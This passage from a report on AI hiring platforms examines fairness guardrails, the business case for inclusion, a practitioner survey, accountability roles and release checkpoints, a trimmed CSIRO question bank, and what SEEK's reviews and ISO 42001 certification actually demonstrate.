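Total applications may also be the wrong measure to protect. If the change leads people to send fewer hopeless applications, the total falls but nobody is worse off. Applications that lead to shortlisting are closer to what employers pay for, though they take longer to count. A guardrail only limits the damage, so the team also needs a measure of success, such as whether people with career gaps apply for more jobs that suit them.

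If ten changes each reduced applications by 0.9%, the platform would lose 8.6% in total, so it needs a yearly limit on losses as well as a limit for each change. It should also set limits that protect inclusion when it makes changes to raise revenue. For example, it could require evidence that a new paid feature doesn't reduce any group's share of shortlistings by more than an agreed margin.

### The business case for inclusion

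The business case for inclusion is that it pays for itself, because overlooked candidates fill vacancies, employers pay more for advertisements that work, and a platform that tests its software is less likely to face a lawsuit like the one against Workday. The study of exploring models supports the first of these claims. The argument is also useful inside a company, because a team that can promise more placements will get a budget more easily.

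But if profit is the only reason to treat people fairly, there is no reason to do so when it isn't profitable. Suppose it costs A$200,000 to make an application form work with screen readers. Each year another 300 blind people then apply, and 30 of them get jobs. Employers would have filled most of those jobs anyway, so the platform earns little extra, and if it considered only profit it would leave the form as it is. Small groups are especially likely to lose out, because removing a barrier costs about the same however few people it stops, while the extra revenue depends on how many there are.

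There can even be a business case for exclusion. An employer who wants only young staff might pay more for a list without older applicants. But under discrimination law, customers' wishes generally don't excuse a company that discriminates.

Defenders of the business case can reply that a duty achieves little if no one funds the work. SEEK's staff agreed with the principles but still struggled to find time for them. This is a good reason to look for profitable ways to meet a duty, but it doesn't make the duty depend on finding one.

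A platform can use both arguments if it first decides which changes are optional. It must stop unlawful discrimination and provide an application form that every job seeker can complete. For these changes, the team should look for the cheapest method that works, and use guardrails to choose between methods, not to decide whether to act. If correcting an illegal bias reduces applications by 3%, the platform has to accept the loss. It can use the business case to decide how much to spend on improvements beyond that minimum, such as giving unfamiliar candidates a few places near the top of a list.

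## Making the work last inside the organisation

If nobody is responsible for running a fairness test, it may never happen, even after a platform has agreed to pay for it. The SEEK employees whom Bano and colleagues interviewed after the CSIRO workshop couldn't recall seeing its recommendations. CSIRO's survey of people who work on AI suggests that other companies also lose track of this work, especially after launch.

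### A survey of AI practitioners

Between October and December 2024, Malik and colleagues surveyed 61 people who develop, manage or govern AI systems. They found participants through industry networks, mailing lists and social media. About three-quarters worked in development, and just over half had five years' experience or less.

Most respondents supported the principles. 87% agreed that diverse and inclusive data reduces bias, but only 41% said their organisations audited datasets for bias. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between belief and practice, because organisations can act on the belief in other ways, and 54% of respondents said theirs sourced data from diverse groups. The most common practice, at 62%, was anonymising data, which protects privacy but can remove the information a team needs to compare groups.

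Attention to diversity and inclusion also fell after launch, with 59% of respondents saying their organisations considered it before and during development but only 41% saying they did so afterwards. Only 18% reported fully implemented policies. When Malik and colleagues asked about problems in governing this work, 54% chose a lack of clear guidelines and 13% chose resistance from stakeholders. Clearer duties would therefore probably help more than further persuasion, although people who dislike the subject may not have answered the survey.

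The 61 respondents weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, most of these percentages would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Junior developers may also not know what happens elsewhere in their company, and 30% of respondents weren't sure how their organisation evaluated inclusiveness. The survey is therefore better evidence that staff don't know about this work than that companies don't do it.

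### Who answers for what

The table divides the work among five roles, using an invented case in which a platform is about to release a new ranking model.

| Role | Duty | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Answers for each requirement and its deadline | Promises that the new model won't penalise career gaps |
| Trained reviewer in the team | Runs the tests and questions the results | Finds that people with career gaps rank lower than before |
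| Central responsible AI group | Sets methods, holds demographic data and checks reviewers' work | Repeats the test and gets the same result |
| Executive | Decides whether the release goes ahead | Delays it for two weeks |
| Employer | Answers for the settings it chooses | Drops a compulsory question about unbroken employment |

The reviewer needs to work inside the product team to know when a model changes and why. But if the product manager also decides her pay, she will find it hard to delay a launch. SEEK's job advertisement for a *Senior Data Scientist (Responsible AI)* describes a sensible solution, in which the person works with product teams but reports to the Head of Responsible AI. The duties include running experiments and proposing changes, but the advertisement does not mention any power to stop a release.

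A central group can't review everything itself in a company with dozens of AI services. It can do more good by setting common methods and repeating a sample of the reviewers' tests.

The executive's power matters most when a check fails just before a launch. A busy executive who has to step in to stop a release will probably let it go ahead, so the company can have a failed check stop the release automatically. The executive can still override the check, but has to sign a written reason, which leaves a record of who accepted the risk. Some failed checks will be false alarms, so the executive should have to decide within a few days. Nobody whose bonus depends on the launch should make that decision.

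The employer has to take responsibility for its own settings because the platform can't test every combination. If an HR manager makes a payroll certificate compulsory, the platform could show her how many applicants that rules out and prompt her from time to time to check whether she still needs the rule.

### Five checkpoints

These people need fixed points at which to act:

1. At design, the product owner writes the requirements, with a measure and a threshold for each.
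2. At validation, the reviewer tests the model on past data and invented applications before any employer sees its rankings.
3. At release, the executive compares the results of a live trial with the thresholds.
4. During monitoring, the reviewer repeats the tests on a schedule and after every change to the model or its instructions.
5. At retirement, the product owner makes sure that no employer still uses the old model, deletes demographic data that nobody needs any more, and keeps the records that the law requires.

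A model's retirement is easy to neglect because the team has usually moved on to the replacement. But an applicant may complain months later about a ranking from the old model, and the platform can't investigate if it no longer has a record of which version ranked her.

SEEK's *Impact Report 2026* (2026) lists checkpoints at design, validation, monitoring and retirement. It doesn't list a separate one for release, though SEEK may treat release as part of validation. A separate release check is useful because a test on old data can't show how employers will respond to a new ranking.

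### Cutting 253 questions to nine

Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2025), in *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity*, describe 253 questions they developed at CSIRO for reviewing AI systems. They wrote 128 questions based on CSIRO's guidelines and had GPT-4o write another 230. After merging the two sets, they removed duplicates and questions that asked for opinions. They later added 15 questions based on problems described in earlier research and 15 from an existing question bank on responsible AI.

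The final version of the question bank has 57 questions on humans, 53 on data, 92 on process, 23 on system and 28 on governance, according to CSIRO's *A Question Bank to Assess Inclusive AI* (2026). CSIRO has published a sample of 25, and anyone who wants the rest has to ask the researchers.

Shams and colleagues tested the bank by having GPT-4o play 70 people in 14 jobs, such as data scientist and product manager, and comment on the questions. The simulated staff praised the bank, and the researchers reworded seven questions in response to their comments. They had not tried the bank in a real project when they described it. The simulation is weak evidence that the bank works, because GPT-4o had helped to write the bank and the simulated staff had no real deadlines to meet.

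The question bank is also too long for a routine review, since at ten minutes a question, one feature would take 42 hours. A team can start with an example from Shams and colleagues, in which a company's hiring software selects fewer minority applicants than others with similar qualifications. The researchers apply 16 of the questions to this example, covering demographic data, effects on different groups, records of bias fixes, testing and monitoring.

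Those 16 questions leave out complaints, what to do when the software goes wrong, and who is responsible. Another seven questions in the bank deal with these. Many of the 23 overlap, so a team reviewing a ranking model could merge them into nine. The evidence in this table is invented.

| Question for the team | Numbers in the bank | Evidence to show | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | 247–248 | A name and a deputy | Design |
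| Which groups could the ranking harm? | 71–72 | Notes from interviews with job seekers | Design |
| How accurate is our demographic data? | 66–67 | The share of applicants who answered, and a count of conflicting answers | Validation |
| Do the data contain wrong labels or proxies? | 146–148 | A blind review of rejected applications | Validation |
| What have we done to reduce bias? | 143–144 | A dated list of fixes and their effects | Validation |
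| Does the model work in real conditions? | 149–150 | Results by group from a live trial | Release |
| What will we do if it goes wrong? | 183–184 | A plan for restoring the old model, and the date of the last rehearsal | Release |
| Are the results still acceptable? | 161–165 | The two most recent tests | Monitoring |
| Can people report harm, and do we act on it? | 18, 20–21 | Three recent complaints and their outcomes | Monitoring |

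The evidence column matters because teams can answer many of the original questions with a simple yes. Few teams would answer no to "Does the AI system respect human rights, diversity, and autonomy of individuals?", for example. Teams will find it harder to claim that a complaints process works when the reviewer wants to see three complaints. The team should also add a question about retiring a model, such as which employers still use the old one.

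The product owner should assign the questions, because some may go unanswered if people choose their own. When GPT-4o chose relevant questions for the 14 jobs, it picked none from the system pillar for eight of them, including data scientist and product manager. Real staff might choose differently, but they could also leave out whole groups of questions.

A short review will miss some problems. For example, this one leaves out Indigenous people's control over their data and whether disabled people can use the feature. A team reviewing an application form would need to add accessibility back. Once a year, it could also answer ten questions chosen at random from the rest of the bank, to look for problems it hadn't thought of.

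### A process for employers

CSIRO wrote its questions mainly for people who develop or govern AI. Diversity Council Australia's *Inclusive AI at Work in Recruitment* (2023) is for employers that are thinking of using an AI recruitment tool. It has five steps:

1. Team up: form a diverse group to assess the tool.
2. Reflect: work out how experienced the organisation is with AI and with diversity and inclusion.
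3. Educate: teach the group how bias affects recruitment in general.
4. Acquire: teach the group how bias affects AI recruitment in particular.
5. Decide: use a checklist to decide whether and how to use the tool.

According to Diversity Council Australia's *DCA Releases Guidelines to Reduce Bias in AI Recruitment*, the council consulted people representing marginalised job seekers, as well as employers, academics and technical experts. This is a clear advantage over testing questions on characters played by GPT-4o. The process also suits an HR department better than the question bank does, because it doesn't depend on anyone being able to inspect a model.

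Its main weakness is that the public outline ends with the decision to use a tool and has no step for checking the results afterwards. Only the council's members can see the full guidelines and checklist, so a small employer outside the council has little more than the five headings to work from.

Employers also need information from the supplier. Lisa Annese, the council's chief executive when it published the guidelines, told HCAMag that employers should find out who designed a tool and what data it was trained on. A platform could give employers its nine answers along with the evidence. Each employer would then need to check only its own settings, and check them again whenever it changed them or the platform changed the model.

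### SEEK since the workshop

SEEK reports that it completed responsible AI reviews of 94% of its high-priority services in the year to June 2026. These services include job search, recommendations and the tools that help employers find candidates. In each review, SEEK reassesses the risks and identifies controls.

This figure is less informative than it seems. SEEK also reported 94% for the previous year, in its *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025), and both times it planned to review the rest the following year. The services left out may not have been the same both times, because the high-priority list depends partly on which services have changed since their last assessment. SEEK doesn't say how many services are on the list or how many reviews led to a change in a product.

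During the 2026 financial year, SEEK also set up an executive Responsible AI Forum to oversee its AI strategy and responsible AI framework. Previously, a Data Trust Committee that included six executives met quarterly to oversee the framework and other data risks. A forum that deals only with AI can probably examine each decision more closely. SEEK doesn't say whether the forum can delay a release or has ever done so.

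SEEK is also developing a search filter for jobs where employers are actively inviting First Nations applicants. It expected to launch the filter between July and December 2026. Job seekers choose whether to use the filter, so SEEK doesn't need to ask about their ethnicity. The filter should make these jobs easier to find, but it won't show whether First Nations job seekers get fewer badges than other people.

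There is no good evidence that the workshop led to any of these changes. SEEK attributes the filter to its own research, customer feedback and advice from its First Nations adviser. It set up a responsible AI team in 2017, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *SEEK's AI Lead Speaks at Global Talent Summit* (2026). SEEK's *Sustainability Report 2024* (2024) lists "continued responsible AI reviews" among that year's work. SEEK named CSIRO's diversity and inclusion team as a partner in 2025, so the researchers may have had some influence, but nobody has shown what it was.

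SEEK publishes figures by group for its own workforce, but doesn't appear to do so for any of its AI services. In the 2026 financial year, women made up 48% of its new hires and 38% of its senior managers. SEEK has also started asking people who apply to work there how they describe their gender. The question is voluntary, and the hiring team can't see the answers. SEEK could ask the job seekers on its platform a similar question, and publish badge rates by gender as regularly as its workforce figures.

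Indeed has published even less about its progress. In *How we're championing responsible AI in HR Tech*, it says it has a responsible AI team drawn from different parts of the company and tools that ensure products are tested for fairness before, during and after launch. But it doesn't give any results there or say how many products it has tested.

### What ISO 42001 certifies

SEEK also gained ISO 42001 certification in the 2026 financial year for its management of AI in the products that job seekers and employers use. This international standard specifies requirements for creating, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system (KPMG, 2026), which consists of the policies, duties, risk assessments and records that an organisation uses to control its AI.

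An outside auditor checks whether the organisation meets the requirements. The law firm MinterEllison (2026) passed one of these audits, and BSI (2026) certified a cybersecurity consultancy. Such different businesses can meet the same standard because it covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't set a minimum impact ratio for a ranking model.

SEEK's certificate is therefore good evidence that SEEK has assigned duties and keeps records, and that an outsider has checked them. It doesn't show that women or First Nations job seekers get the badge as often as other people with similar qualifications. Suppliers can easily blur this difference. In *Sapia.ai certified to ISO/IEC 42001*, the AI hiring software company calls its certificate "independent proof" that all its AI follows a framework of "integrity, accountability, and fairness". A company can follow such a framework and still have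 a model that treats a group unfairly.

### Telling practice from paperwork

People who can't attend a company's reviews can still look for their effects. The most convincing effect is a release that the company changed or delayed because of a test, since this costs money and is awkward to admit. LinkedIn, for instance, reported both the bias in its similar-profiles model and the fixes that barely helped. If a company completes dozens of reviews and never reports a change, its software may be unusually good, but more likely the reviews are shallow or the company isn't disclosing the changes.

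A published result is useful if it includes the rate for each group, the number of people and the date. Workday's audit of Spotlight has limits, but it gives outsiders results to examine. Companies can choose which results to publish, so a series that includes some bad years is more believable than a single good result.

Outsiders should also be able to find out who is responsible for a feature. SEEK has publicly named Grant Wright as its executive for AI, but a job seeker with a misleading badge needs to reach whoever can fix it. A job title and a contact address on the feature's help page would be enough, and wouldn't expose a junior employee to public blame.

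Finally, a company can show what it did about complaints. Job seekers can report any advertisement on SEEK as discriminatory, and SEEK reviews every report. SEEK's *Modern Slavery Statement* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 2,700 advertisements in the year to June 2025 after manual reviews or verified complaints. SEEK therefore acts on complaints about advertisements, but readers can't tell from the total how many were discriminatory. Nor can job seekers learn from it what happens to complaints about rankings or badges. To close a complaint like Esther's properly, SEEK would have to check whether the model had misjudged the job seeker, tell her what it found, and correct the model if it was misleading other people in the same way.
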